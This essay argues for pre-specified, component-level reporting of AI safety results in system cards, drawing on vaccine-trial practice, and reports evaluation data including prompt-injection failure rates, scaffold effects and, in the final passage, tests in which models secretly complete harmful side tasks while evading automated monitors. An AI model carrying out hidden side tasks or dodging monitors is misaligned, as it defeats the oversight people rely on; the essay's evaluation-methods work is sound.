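OpenAI reported two kinds of attack separately when it updated its system card for GPT-5.6 in August. For GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three versions, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives a failure rate of about 0.05% for attacks typed directly into the chat and an average of 3.77% for attacks hidden in outside content. A pooled rate could fall anywhere between these two figures, depending on how many attacks of each kind OpenAI included.

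### An attempt to measure the reliability of a total

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested whether safety scores survive a change in how people use a model. Developers often wrap a model in a scaffold, software that breaks up a task, calls the model several times or gives it tools. Gringras put the same questions to six models directly and through three scaffolds:

- In ReAct, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator.
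- In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the first answer, which the first copy can then revise.
- In map-reduce, the model splits the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the answers.

The full design used 2,617 questions from four safety benchmarks and produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696 of them, mostly because the wrong version of Gemini had answered, and analysed the other 60,112. The overall safety rate was 75.9% for direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

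The fall with map-reduce came from only two of the four benchmarks:

| What the benchmark tests | Safe when asked directly | Change with map-reduce, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding social bias | 90.8% | −8.3 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 83.5% | −19.3 |
| Refusing only what it should | 74.5% | +8.4 |
| Not simply agreeing with the user | 33.8% | +0.4 |
| All four | 75.9% | −7.3 |

The 0.4 in the fourth row is itself an average of large changes in opposite directions. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6 became 16.8 points worse and Llama 4 became 18.8 points better on the same questions.

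Omitting a benchmark from one model's total can change which model ranks first. When models are asked directly, Gemini 3 Pro has the highest overall safety rate at 89.6%, followed by Opus 4.6 at 85.2%. But Gemini's total leaves out the fourth benchmark because the excluded responses came from it, and every other model did badly on that benchmark. Gringras notes the omission. If Opus's total left out the same benchmark, it would be about 94%, higher than Gemini's.

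Safety rates also varied with question format. In a separate experiment with 4,400 evaluations, five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words. Their safety rate was higher in the open format by 4.8 percentage points for social bias, 5.7 for misconceptions and 19.6 for sycophancy (simply agreeing with the user). On the sycophancy questions, GPT-5.2 had a higher safety rate than Opus 4.6 in multiple choice (57.1% to 42.1%) but a lower one in the open format (60.0% to 75.0%). These gaps may partly reflect the grading, because a program checked the multiple-choice answers against a key while another model judged the open ones.

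Format probably explains part of the map-reduce result too. When the model split up a multiple-choice question, the parts almost never included the answer options. Putting the options back recovered 40% to 91% of the loss for four models, but none of it for Llama 4.

The scoring rule could also change the conclusions. Gringras compared a model judge with a simpler program that looked for keywords typical of refusals. Relying on the keyword program would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. For example, it flagged 39.3% of intermediate steps as leaking harmful information, while the judge flagged 4.4%.

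Finally, Gringras estimated how reliably one composite score would distinguish the models. The measure, called a generalizability coefficient, runs from 0 to 1:

$$G = \frac{\text{variance between models}}{\text{variance between models} + \text{variance from the choice of tests}}$$

Here "tests" covers both the benchmarks and the scaffolds. If *G* is close to 1, another set of similar tests would rank the models in nearly the same order, while if it is close to 0, the ranking depends almost entirely on which tests the evaluator picked. Gringras estimates *G* at 0.251. Given that estimate and the variance in the study, the models' underlying averages have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the choice of tests adds variation of about 4.5 points.

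The estimate of 0.251 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.000 to 0.879, so a composite score could be useless for ranking these models or very good at it. The estimate therefore doesn't prove that totals are unreliable. The interval is wide mainly because the calculation uses only five models, and 60,112 evaluations can't make up for that. Gringras obtained the interval by repeatedly drawing five models at random from those five, with repeats allowed, so each draw contains only 3.4 different models on average. The estimate also rises to 0.58 without the benchmark on agreeing with the user and falls to 0.00 if the excluded responses are put back in.

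Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to release a model. That is reasonable if people must show that a total is reliable before they use it. But the opposite changes in Opus and Llama are better evidence against pooling, because they don't depend on an estimate from five models. That estimate also applies only to this mix of benchmarks, none of which sorts failures by severity. A total for one kind of harm might be either more or less reliable.

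Gringras proposes a Scaffold Safety Scorecard for model cards, which deliberately has no total. It has three parts:

- a table of safety rates, with a row for each kind of safety and a column for each way of using the model
- the number needed to harm, meaning how many requests it takes, on average, for a scaffold to produce one more unsafe response than direct use
- a stamp recording how the evaluators did the work, including whether they fixed the analysis in advance and hid the models' identities from the graders.

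The table would have prevented most of the confusion described above, but it still counts every unsafe response equally, so a developer would have to add severity levels. The number needed to harm can also be pooled across benchmarks, which hides the differences between them. For map-reduce, it is 5 for misconceptions and 12 for social bias, but 14 over all four benchmarks because results on the other two did not get worse.

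Gringras built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, which could have biased the results. Without Opus, the pooled fall with map-reduce shrinks from 7.3 points to 5.6, so the main finding doesn't depend on that model.

### Why people want one number

A developer has to decide whether to release a model, and a customer usually has to choose one model. Both decisions require weighing the results for different outcome classes against each other. If the developer publishes no total, readers may make a worse one by averaging whatever percentages they find.

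A large table also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer compares a new model with the old one in all 64 cells of a table that divides results by policy area and severity. If the models were equally safe and the cells were independent, tests at the usual 5% level would find about three differences by chance, and the probability of at least one would be 96%. The developer and its critics could each cite the differences that supported their case.

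The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which means testing each cell at about 0.08%. But this makes real changes harder to detect, especially in the severe rows, where there are few failures. A total needs only one test and uses all the data.

Trials often get a single answer by choosing one outcome as primary instead of averaging them all. In *A trial platform to assess approved SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in immunocompromised patients*, Speich, Chammartin and colleagues (2021) planned to compare the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna vaccines in people with HIV or an organ transplant. They also planned to look at illness and safety, but they chose a sample size of 380 to answer one question about antibodies three months after the first dose. An AI developer could likewise make severe failures its primary outcome.

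For a release decision, the developer could also set a limit for each severity level and require the model to meet all of them. If the limit were 10 severe failures in 10,000 requests, model B would fail however few minor failures it had. This gives a yes or no without letting a drop in minor failures offset severe ones. It works best with a few limits, because each extra one makes a safe model more likely to fail by chance.

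### Weighting by severity

If the developer wants a total, it can make severe failures count more. Designers of Covid-19 vaccine trials considered such a score, called a burden-of-disease score. In the simplest version, a participant scores 0 for no disease, 1 for a non-severe case and 2 for a severe case. The researchers then compare the average scores in the two groups.

If severe cases counted double in the Pfizer-BioNTech trial, the vaccine group, with 8 cases (1 severe), would score 9, and the placebo group, with 162 cases (3 severe), would score 165. The reduction would be 94.5%, almost the same as the ordinary efficacy of 95%, because so few cases were severe. If a severe case counted 100 times as much as a milder one, the reduction would be about 77%, and one patient would account for most of the vaccine group's score.

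For the two models, let a minor failure count 1 and a severe failure count *w*. Model A scores 300 and model B scores 200 + 50*w*, where lower is better:

| Weight of a severe failure | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 250 | B |
| 2 | 300 | 300 | Tie |
| 5 | 300 | 450 | A |
| 100 | 300 | 5,200 | A |

The weights from the burden-of-disease score happen to give A and B the same total. Most people would say that complete instructions for making a nerve agent are more than twice as bad as a careless remark about cannabis, so most reasonable weights favour A. But if "severe" covered less extreme outputs, a weight of 1.5 might be defensible, and that would favour B.

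Researchers have built a more detailed score for dangerous scientific advice. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *SciHazard*, wrote 2,400 hazardous questions in 12 disciplines, along with 600 legitimate ones to test for over-refusal. They score each response to a hazardous question as

$$S = H \times R \times \frac{E + N}{8}$$

*H* is the severity of the question, from 1 to 5. *R* is 0 if the model refuses and 1 if it answers. *E* measures how easily someone could carry out the advice, and *N* measures how much it adds to what is already public, each from 1 to 4. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer scores between 0.25 and 5.

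The formula contains several judgements that are easy to miss. Twenty of the mildest answers have the same total as one complete and novel answer to a question at the highest level. Because *E* and *N* are added, a workable textbook recipe (*E* = 4, *N* = 1) scores the same as a new idea that nobody could carry out (*E* = 1, *N* = 4). *H* depends on the question rather than the answer, so even a vague reply to a very dangerous question scores at least 1.25.

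Two sets of assumptions show how much this matters for models A and B. In the first, minor failures are answers to level 2 questions with *E* and *N* both rated 2, so each scores 1. Severe failures are answers to level 5 questions with both rated 4, so each scores 5. Model A then has the lower, and so better, total, with 300 against 450. In the second, all the failures are answers to level 4 questions. The severe ones have ratings of 4 and 3 and score 3.5 each, while the minor ones still have ratings of 2 and 2 but now score 2 each. Model B is then slightly better, with 575 against 600.

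Splitting the judgement into separate ratings seems to make grading more consistent. Three experts rated responses to 173 questions, and Li and colleagues measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement was 0.81 for *E* and 0.77 for *N*, but only 0.57 when the experts gave one overall rating for harm. It was 0.83 for the combined score, perhaps partly because the experts did not each choose their own value of *H*. This is a good reason to ask graders for separate ratings, but it doesn't show that a level 5 question deserves five times the weight of a level 1 question, since experts can agree on every rating and still disagree about the weights.

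A weighted total is also hard to interpret by itself. In the same study, research agents, which search for information and plan their own work, scored 32.3% higher on average than ordinary language models. They could have scored higher by refusing less often, by giving more dangerous answers or both. Li and colleagues had to go back to the parts of the score to explain that both had happened.

### Publishing the components beside the total

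Clinical trials have long used composite endpoints, which combine several outcomes, often because each one alone is too rare. The accepted rule is to publish the result for each component beside the total. Johnson & Johnson, for example, reported efficacy against severe or critical disease beside its primary endpoint, which also included moderate cases. Readers could see that efficacy was not lower against the more serious cases.

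The same rule would work for a system card. If every severity level improves, the new model is better under any positive weights, and the total is a fair summary. If some levels improve and others get worse, the total depends on the weights, so the developer should publish those too and say at what weight the ranking changes. For models A and B, the entry could look like this:

| | Minor | Severe | Unweighted total | Total with severe failures counted five times |
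|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| Model B | 200 | 50 | 250 | 450 |

A note underneath would say that B has the lower total only if a severe failure counts less than twice as much as a minor one. A reader who disagrees with the factor of five can use another number.

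## Fixing the table before the results are known

A developer that decides how heavily to weight severe failures after seeing the results can choose which of two models comes out ahead. It has similar freedom in choosing which rows to include, where to divide severity levels, and which model version to test. Clinical trials limit this freedom through pre-specification, which means writing down the outcomes, definitions and analyses before the results are known.

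### How a trial commits itself

Before the first volunteer joins, the sponsor enters the trial in a public registry, which records the date of each entry and lists the primary and secondary outcomes. The protocol describes how investigators will recruit volunteers, identify cases and follow people up. The statistical analysis plan fixes the calculations, including whom to include and what result will count as success.

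Blinding stops the investigators from adjusting the plan to suit the results, but it also means that independent experts who can see the unblinded results have to watch for harm during the trial. These experts form a data and safety monitoring board. The five Covid-19 vaccine trials backed by the US government shared a single board of 11 members and had closely matched analysis plans, as Mena Lora and colleagues describe. The manufacturers remained the trials' sponsors.

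The analysis plan also has to limit false successes. Every extra endpoint, cell in a large table, or look at the data raises the risk of one. If a vaccine does nothing, testing a single endpoint both halfway through the trial and at the end raises the chance of a false success from 5% to about 8%.

One remedy is to split the 5%, testing two endpoints at 2.5% each. Another is to rank the endpoints and test the second only if the first succeeds. Each test can then use the full 5%, but if the first endpoint fails, researchers can't claim success on the second, however good its result looks.

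### Two primary endpoints in one trial

Pfizer's MATISSE trial, published in 2023, tested a vaccine given during pregnancy to protect babies from respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in infants. It enrolled 7,358 women in 18 countries. The two primary endpoints were any RSV illness of the lower airways that led to medical care, and severe cases of that illness.

According to *Respiratory Syncytial Virus Prophylaxis*, a review of ways to protect infants, an endpoint succeeded only if the lower end of its confidence interval was above 20%. These were the results for the first 90 days after birth, with case counts from the trial's report in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

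| Primary endpoint | Cases, vaccine group | Cases, placebo group | Efficacy (99.5% interval) | Criterion met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe illness | 6 | 33 | 81.8% (40.6–96.3) | Yes |
| Any medically attended illness | 24 | 56 | 57.1% (14.7–79.8) | No |

The intervals are wider than the usual 95% ones because Pfizer was testing two endpoints and had planned to look at the data early. The second result, 24 cases against 56, would have passed with a 95% interval, which would have started at about 30%, comfortably above the limit. But Pfizer had already committed to the stricter test.

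The plan also gave the vaccine two chances to succeed. According to the investigators' abstract in *Proceedings of the 2023 International Maternal Newborn Health Conference* (2024), they would run the final analysis if either endpoint showed significant efficacy at 90 days. If Pfizer had ranked the endpoints instead of splitting the 5% between them, the intervals would have been narrower, and the result for any medically attended illness might have met the criterion. Either plan would have been reasonable, but only if Pfizer chose it before seeing the results.

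The vaccine may have prevented milder illness even though it missed the criterion. *Effectiveness of Maternal Respiratory Syncytial Virus Vaccination in Conferring Infant Immunity* reports an estimated efficacy of 51.3% against any medically attended illness by 180 days. But because Pfizer had named both endpoints in advance and published both results, reviewers could state plainly that the vaccine had met one of its two primary endpoints.

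### AstraZeneca's 79%

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its vaccine had shown 79% efficacy against symptomatic Covid-19 in its US trial, based on 141 cases. The monitoring board had seen more recent data and objected. Early the next day, the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases made the objection public, saying the board was concerned that the company might have used outdated information. On 25 March, AstraZeneca published an analysis of 190 cases, with an efficacy of 76% (68% to 82%).

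The correction hardly changed the case for the vaccine, since 79% lies well within the later interval, but the episode shows a limit of pre-specification. AstraZeneca replied that the 79% came from a pre-specified interim analysis of data up to 17 February. The company could therefore follow its plan and still announce a figure that more recent data had lowered. The public found out within a day because the board had the same data and was independent of the company.

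### What happened to the outcomes of 67 trials

A registry entry does little good if nobody compares it with the published paper, and most trials get less attention than a Covid-19 vaccine. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) made that comparison for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol dated before the trial began, so they used the registry entry for the rest. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper declared the change.

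The papers correctly reported 74 of 97 planned primary outcomes. They left out 367 of 818 planned secondary outcomes and added 365 new outcomes without saying that they were new. The researchers found discrepancies in 58 trials and sent the journal a correction letter about each one:

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
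| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |

*The Lancet* took an average of 150 days to publish a letter. Editors at *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked the space to report every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of new outcomes the papers added. The *New England Journal of Medicine*'s editors also said that any interested reader could compare the paper with the protocol and registry entry. This comparison took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

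The editors of *Annals* made a better argument, that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship" because a plan can turn out to be wrong, and that registry entries are often vague or out of date. Vague entries do make trials harder to check, but the researchers had objected only to undeclared changes of plan. They disclosed that they had added two outcomes to their own study after it started.

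These counts measure how often papers broke a reporting rule rather than bias, because the researchers didn't judge whether each change favoured the treatment. However, they cite a review of earlier studies in which switched outcomes favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials that could be assessed.

All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, although the *New England Journal of Medicine* said it had never required authors to comply. The latest version, the *CONSORT 2025 statement*, asks authors to give the registration date and say where readers can find the protocol and analysis plan. It also asks them to report results for every primary and secondary outcome, with both absolute and relative measures for yes-or-no outcomes, and to disclose any outcome or analysis they had not pre-specified, with the reason.

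The timing of a change matters too, because people who already know the results can pick an endpoint that favours the treatment. The *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* describes a heart trial in which deaths were rarer than expected. The committee running the trial added a second primary endpoint, death or hospital admission for heart disease, after an analysis that did not reveal which group was doing better.

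CONSORT asks authors to define each outcome in four parts, and a developer could define a row of a system card in the same way:

| Part of the definition | MATISSE | Possible row in a system card |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Severe RSV illness that led to medical care | Harmful output at level 3 or above on a dated version of the severity scale |
| Result for each case | Whether the infant had the illness | Highest level reached in the conversation |
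| Summary | Share of infants | Share of conversations |
| Time point | 90 days after birth | Released version of the model, without a system prompt |

### How Anthropic's tests changed between cards

In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic listed three changes to its single-request tests since the cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. It added a category for illegal substances and moved disordered eating out of the category for suicide and self-harm. It also merged its tests on child grooming and sexualisation, to match a revised internal policy.

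The added category made the new model look worse, so a developer that cared only about flattering its model would have left it out. Mythos Preview's harmless response rate was 97.84%, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes almost all of the gap to illegal substances, where Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%. On a harder set of prompts that didn't cover illegal substances, the models were almost equal, at 99.14% and 99.19%.

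Another change favoured the new model. Anthropic added 12 harder cases to its test of malicious coding requests. On the expanded test, Mythos Preview refused 96.72% of requests and Opus 4.6 refused 83.31%. The company says the older models scored lower than in previous cards because they did not consistently refuse new tasks that involved creating ransomware. Ransomware belongs in such a test, but readers can't tell how much of the 13-point lead would remain on the old cases.

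Splitting a category can also change a score even if the model stays the same. Mythos Preview failed on 0.42% of the prompts about suicide and self-harm and 1.80% of those about disordered eating. If the two sets had been combined, with disordered eating making up a fifth of the prompts, the failure rate would have been about 0.70%. The split makes the row for suicide and self-harm look better, but it also exposes the weaker result on disordered eating.

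For Claude Sonnet 5, in June, Anthropic substantially revised its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance to keep up with new forms of misuse. Such revisions are why it warns that older models' scores may differ from those in earlier cards. Two models' failure rates on single harmful requests show how large the differences can be:

| Model | April card | June card | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
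| Mythos Preview, with thinking | 2.65% | 4.14% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.47% | 2.29% | 56% |

The similar increases suggest that the June test was harder or the grading stricter. On the June test, Sonnet 5's failure rate was 46% higher than Sonnet 4.6's. Comparing Sonnet 5's 3.35% in June with Sonnet 4.6's 1.47% in April would make it seem that failures had more than doubled. Anthropic retests older models for each card, which allows the fairer comparison, but the notes to these results attribute the differences only to "routine evaluation updates".

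### A table that can change

Developers have good reasons to revise their tests. Some tests become too easy, as Anthropic's automated browser test did when attacks on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 almost never succeeded. Test prompts can leak into later models' training data, so that a good score partly reflects memory. Users also find new ways to misuse models. If developers could never change the table, it would gradually become a worse measure of the harms that matter.

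A replacement test can have its own bias. For the new browser test, professional attackers designed attacks against Opus 4.6 and succeeded at least once in 80.41% of 148 environments. When Anthropic tried the same attacks on Mythos Preview, they worked in only one environment. The company acknowledges that attacks designed for Opus 4.6 may miss weaknesses specific to Mythos Preview, so the comparison probably makes the newer model look more secure than it is.

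A developer could start by publishing the names and definitions of the rows, with a date, before it tests the model. The date alone proves little, because a developer could test a model overnight and publish a "plan" the next morning, whereas a vaccine trial needs months to collect cases. To avoid this suspicion, the developer could include the plan for its next model in the current system card, before the final version of that model exists.

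The prompts should stay private, or they may end up in training data. The developer can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short string that would almost certainly be different if anyone changed the file. An auditor who later receives the prompts can use the hash to check that they are the originals.

When the developer revises a test, it should run the old and new versions side by side for one release. Anthropic's harmless response rates already fill three of the four cells that this requires:

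| | April test | June test |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 98.53% | 97.71% |
| Sonnet 5 | Not published | 96.65% |

If Sonnet 5 had scored about 97.9% on the April test, it would have failed 46% more often than Sonnet 4.6 on both tests, and the revision wouldn't have affected the comparison. If it had scored 98.5%, the whole decline would have come from the revision. A test that has become too easy may be worth keeping longer, because it can still show that a new model is worse.

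The card should also list every row that the developer has added, split, merged or dropped, with the reason. For Mythos Preview, the list could look like this:

| Row | Change | Reason | Extra result to publish once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal substances | Added | To measure and encourage improvement | Total without this row |
| Disordered eating | Split from suicide and self-harm | To test it specifically | Result for the old combined set |
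| Child sexual abuse and exploitation | Merged from two tests | To match a revised policy | Results for the two old tests |
| Browser attacks | Replaced | Attacks on the old test almost never succeeded | Result on the old test |

Anthropic's card contains most of the information for the first three columns, though it is scattered over several pages. The company has also explained gaps in its results. It marked two models "n/a" on the revised surveillance tests because it had withdrawn them after a US export control directive. For Claude Opus 4.1, a minor update in August 2025, it ran an abridged set of safety tests and explained why in the *Claude 4 1 System Card*.

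If testers discover an unexpected kind of harm, the developer should still report it, but label its row as added after testing began.

### Many versions of one model

A vaccine sponsor fixes the formula before a late-stage trial, while an AI developer keeps changing its model and saves many snapshots. Unless it states otherwise, Anthropic reports results for the final snapshot. For biological weapons, it tests several snapshots and a version without safeguards, then reports the highest score, because it wants to know the most the model could do. Both rules are sensible, and a developer should state in its plan which one applies to each row of the table.

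Testing many snapshots and publishing the best result can make a model look safer than it is. Suppose that ten snapshots each produce a severe output once in 1,000 requests on average, and the developer tests each on 2,000 independent requests. Any one snapshot has about a 14% chance of showing no severe outputs, but the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is about 77%. A developer that released that snapshot and published its test result would report zero severe outputs for a model no safer than the other nine.

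To avoid this, the developer can choose the snapshot using one set of prompts and report results from another set that it has not used during development. The plan should state how the developer will choose the snapshot and what it will do if the final test reveals a problem. The developer can still change the model at that stage and test it again on fresh prompts, as long as it publishes the results of both rounds.

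The same applies to safeguards. In its malicious coding test, Anthropic compared each model's results with and without an extra reminder to check whether files were malicious. It reported the better score because it now uses the reminder only for models that benefit from it. But the better of two noisy scores tends to be slightly too high, and a second set of prompts would correct that too.

Gringras's study of scaffolds was pre-registered, which shows that this is already possible for model tests. Unlike a developer, though, an independent researcher who tests finished models doesn't have to choose among snapshots. Anthropic has committed in advance to part of a table. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, it tests models against written thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishes the findings.

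A threshold is much less useful if the developer can decide what crossing it means after seeing the result. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared too easy and used simulated people as targets. Both criticisms are fair, but Anthropic's influence-campaign test had already used a simulated platform in April. The company could therefore have said before testing Mythos 5.1 whether a high score would count or would lead to a study with human participants.

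## Checking a published card for selective emphasis

A plan fixes what a sponsor measures, but the sponsor can still choose which results to announce. In January 2021 the Butantan Institute, a public vaccine maker in São Paulo, had a registered trial with written outcome classes and a result for each one. It announced the two highest figures first, 78% and 100%, and gave the main result, 50%, five days later.

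### CoronaVac's missing row

The institute was testing CoronaVac, a vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac, in more than 12,000 Brazilian health workers. The trial's main objective, according to *Double-Blind, Randomized, Placebo-Controlled Phase III Clinical Trial* (2020), was to measure efficacy against laboratory-confirmed, symptomatic Covid-19 from two weeks after the second dose.

Crusoé's *Governo de SP diz que Coronavac tem eficácia exigida* reported that on 23 December 2020 the São Paulo state government said CoronaVac had reached the efficacy regulators required, but gave no figure. On 7 January, officials gave figures of 78% and 100%, which an account on 1619 Education described as efficacy against mild cases and against moderate and severe illness, respectively. João Doria, the state governor, went further, and J1 Diário, a Brazilian news site, quoted him as saying that vaccinated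 people would be 78% to 100% less likely to develop Covid-19.

The full results followed on 12 January. The slides in Instituto Butantan's *Vacina do Butantan* (2021) give a result for each class on the World Health Organization's severity scale:

| Outcome class | Vaccine group | Placebo group | Efficacy | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any symptomatic case (score 2 or higher) | 85 | 167 | 50.38% (35.26–61.98) | 12 January |
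| Needed medical assistance (3 or higher) | 7 | 31 | 77.96% (46.15–90.44) | 7 January |
| Needed hospital treatment (4 or higher) | 0 | 7 | 100% | 7 January |

A case required a positive test and at least one of 11 symptoms for two days or more. Officials said the 78% figure covered mild, moderate and severe cases, according to BloombergQuint's *CoronaVac’s Overall Efficacy in Brazil Measured at 50.4%*. The figure left out "very mild" cases, in which people had symptoms but needed no help.

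Those very mild cases made up 214 of the 252, or 85%. There were 78 in the vaccine group and 136 in the placebo group, an efficacy of about 44%. Doria's claim was wrong, because the trial's estimated efficacy against developing Covid-19 at all was 50%. J1 Diário also reported that Dimas Covas, the institute's director, had said 78% of vaccinated participants didn't need medical care. By the institute's counts, 4,646 of 4,653, or 99.8%, didn't need it.

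The 100% was the weakest of the three figures. With 0 cases against 7, the lower end of its interval is about 31%, by the method used earlier for Moderna's and AstraZeneca's zeros. One of Butantan's slides marks the result as not statistically significant, while another gives an interval of 95.42% to 100%. These can't both be right, and that interval is far too narrow for seven cases. Caixin Global's *CoronaVac's Overall Efficacy in Brazil Measured at 50.4%* (2021) reported that on 12 January officials acknowledged the number was small and not yet significant.

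Anvisa, Brazil's health regulator, concluded that there were too few moderate and severe cases to show even a trend. The text of its review mentions one vaccinated participant who was hospitalized, but the table lists none. If the text is correct, the 100% figure falls to 86%. *Efficacy and safety of an inactivated whole-virion SARS-CoV-2 vaccine (CoronaVac)* (Moreira, Patino and colleagues, 2025) reports final efficacy of 44.6% against symptomatic disease and 82.1% against severe disease, so CoronaVac did protect people much better against severe illness, but not completely.

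Even the 50.38% depended on a choice of method. The biologist Fernando Reinach divided the cases by the number of participants and got 49.69%, just below the 50% that regulators required. Butantan had divided by the time each group spent at risk, 724.62 person-years with the vaccine and 706.42 with the placebo. Pesquisa FAPESP's *A more balanced game* quotes an epidemiologist who supports Butantan's method because people joined the trial at different times. The difference is tiny compared with the interval of 35% to 62%, but it puts the two estimates on opposite sides of the threshold.

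Some Brazilian scientists accused the organisers of misleading the public, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in KFF Health News' *China’s Leading Vaccine Less Effective Than Promoted In Latest Brazil Trials*. The researchers who spoke to Pesquisa FAPESP still thought the vaccine was well worth using. One of them, the infectious-disease specialist Raquel Stucchi, called the 78% its "selling feature". She pointed out that the case definition was so sensitive that a runny nose could lead to a test, and that health workers were at higher risk of infection than most people. These are good reasons to emphasise the 78%, but not to leave out the 50%.

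### Spin in trial abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for wording that makes a treatment look better than the results support. Boutron and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2010) looked for spin in 72 reports of randomised trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. Typical examples stressed a secondary outcome or a subgroup in which the treatment had done better.

| Part of the report | Reports with spin |
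|---|---|
| Title | 13 (18%) |
| Results section of the abstract | 27 (38%) |
| Conclusions of the abstract | 42 (58%) |
| Conclusions of the full paper | 36 (50%) |

These rates apply only to trials with a disappointing main result, where the temptation to spin is greatest, and deciding what counts as spin takes some judgement. But spin was more common in the abstract's conclusions, which many doctors read first, than in any other part in the table.

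Spin also seems to influence readers. In a later experiment, Boutron and colleagues (2014) gave 300 clinicians abstracts of cancer trials, either with the original spin or rewritten without it. Those who read the versions with spin rated the treatment about 0.7 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10.

### A procedure for readers

A reader can check a system card in the same way, by comparing the full list of results with the short one:

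1. List every safety result in the body of the card, and mark it better, worse or too close to call against the previous model.
2. Decide which rows matter most before reading the summary.
3. Mark the rows that the developer mentions in the summary, and note whether it gives a figure or only an adjective.
4. Compare the share of worse results in the summary with the share in the body.
5. Check whether the comparison model and test conditions change from row to row.
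6. Compare the rows with those in the developer's previous card, and look for tests that it describes without giving a result.

Suppose that the body has 40 results, of which 10 are worse than before, and that the summary mentions eight, none of them worse. If the developer had picked the eight at random, the chance of this would be

$$\frac{30}{40}\times\frac{29}{39}\times\cdots\times\frac{23}{33}\approx 7.6\%$$

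If the summary had 12 results and still included none of the worse ones, the chance of that happening under random selection would be about 1.5%. Nobody picks results for a summary at random, so this figure only measures how lopsided the summary is.

Counting also works badly for short tables. Butantan announced two of three rows, and choosing two at random would have left out the lowest a third of the time. The missing row was the trial's main objective, which is stronger evidence of selective emphasis and is why the second step comes before the summary.

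Samadi (2026), in *Reading Tables in AI Safety Reports*, proposes seven questions for reading a single table, most of which fit into the fifth step. They cover what the developer tested, the metric, the comparator, any threshold, the safeguards in place, the uncertainty and the claim the table supports. The last question is also useful for the summary, because a sound result in a narrow test can be used to support a broad claim about safety. Samadi adds that asking these questions doesn't imply that anyone has manipulated the table.

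The procedure is slow. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) collected 22 model and system cards for *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, so reading one takes roughly two hours, not counting the time to mark it up.

### Anthropic's Transparency Hub

Many people will read a shorter version instead. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic summarises selected tests for each model. Almost every entry covers catastrophic risks, but the other topics vary:

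| Model | Other tests in the entry | An unfavourable result in the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | Political even-handedness, honesty | Under pressure, it stuck to what it believed less often than Sonnet 5 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Election integrity, safety as an agent | It resisted hidden instructions less well than the most advanced Claude models |
| Opus 5.5 | Disordered eating, attempts to leave a sandbox | Its harmless response rate on disordered eating fell from 96.89% to 95.64% |
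| Fable 5.1 | Suicide and self-harm, attacks during computer use, honesty | It sometimes implied that self-harm was a valid way of coping |

Anthropic therefore doesn't hide every bad result. It also states in these four entries that in August 2026 it raised its estimate of alignment risk (the risk that a model acts in ways the company did not intend) from "very low" to "low". The entries link to the full cards, whose summaries can also be frank. In the executive summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's alignment risk was very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

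The changing topics still make it hard to compare models. Someone who wants to know how Opus 5.5 handles harmful coding requests won't find out from its own entry. The figure is in the entry for Haiku 5.5, where Anthropic compares several models without the extra safeguards in its products:

| Model | Refused harmful coding requests | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 88.5% | 87.5% |
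| Sonnet 5.5 | 85.2% | 79.5% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 84.3% | 82.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 81.0% | 79.5% |

Opus 5.5 has the lowest refusal rate for coding and ties for the lowest on computer tasks. It went along with 19.0% of the harmful coding requests, compared with 11.5% for Mythos 5.1. The coding test has only 61 distinct harmful requests, so part of this gap may be due to chance, but a customer choosing Opus 5.5 for coding would probably want to see it.

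The results on hidden tasks have a similar gap. Anthropic tests whether a model can secretly carry out a harmful side task during an assigned job without an automated monitor catching it. In the Opus 5.5 entry, Anthropic reports that monitors almost always caught the model when they could read its reasoning. The Haiku 5.5 entry adds that on one test where monitors couldn't read the reasoning, Opus 5.5 succeeded 49% of the time and Haiku 5.5 succeeded 6% of the time.

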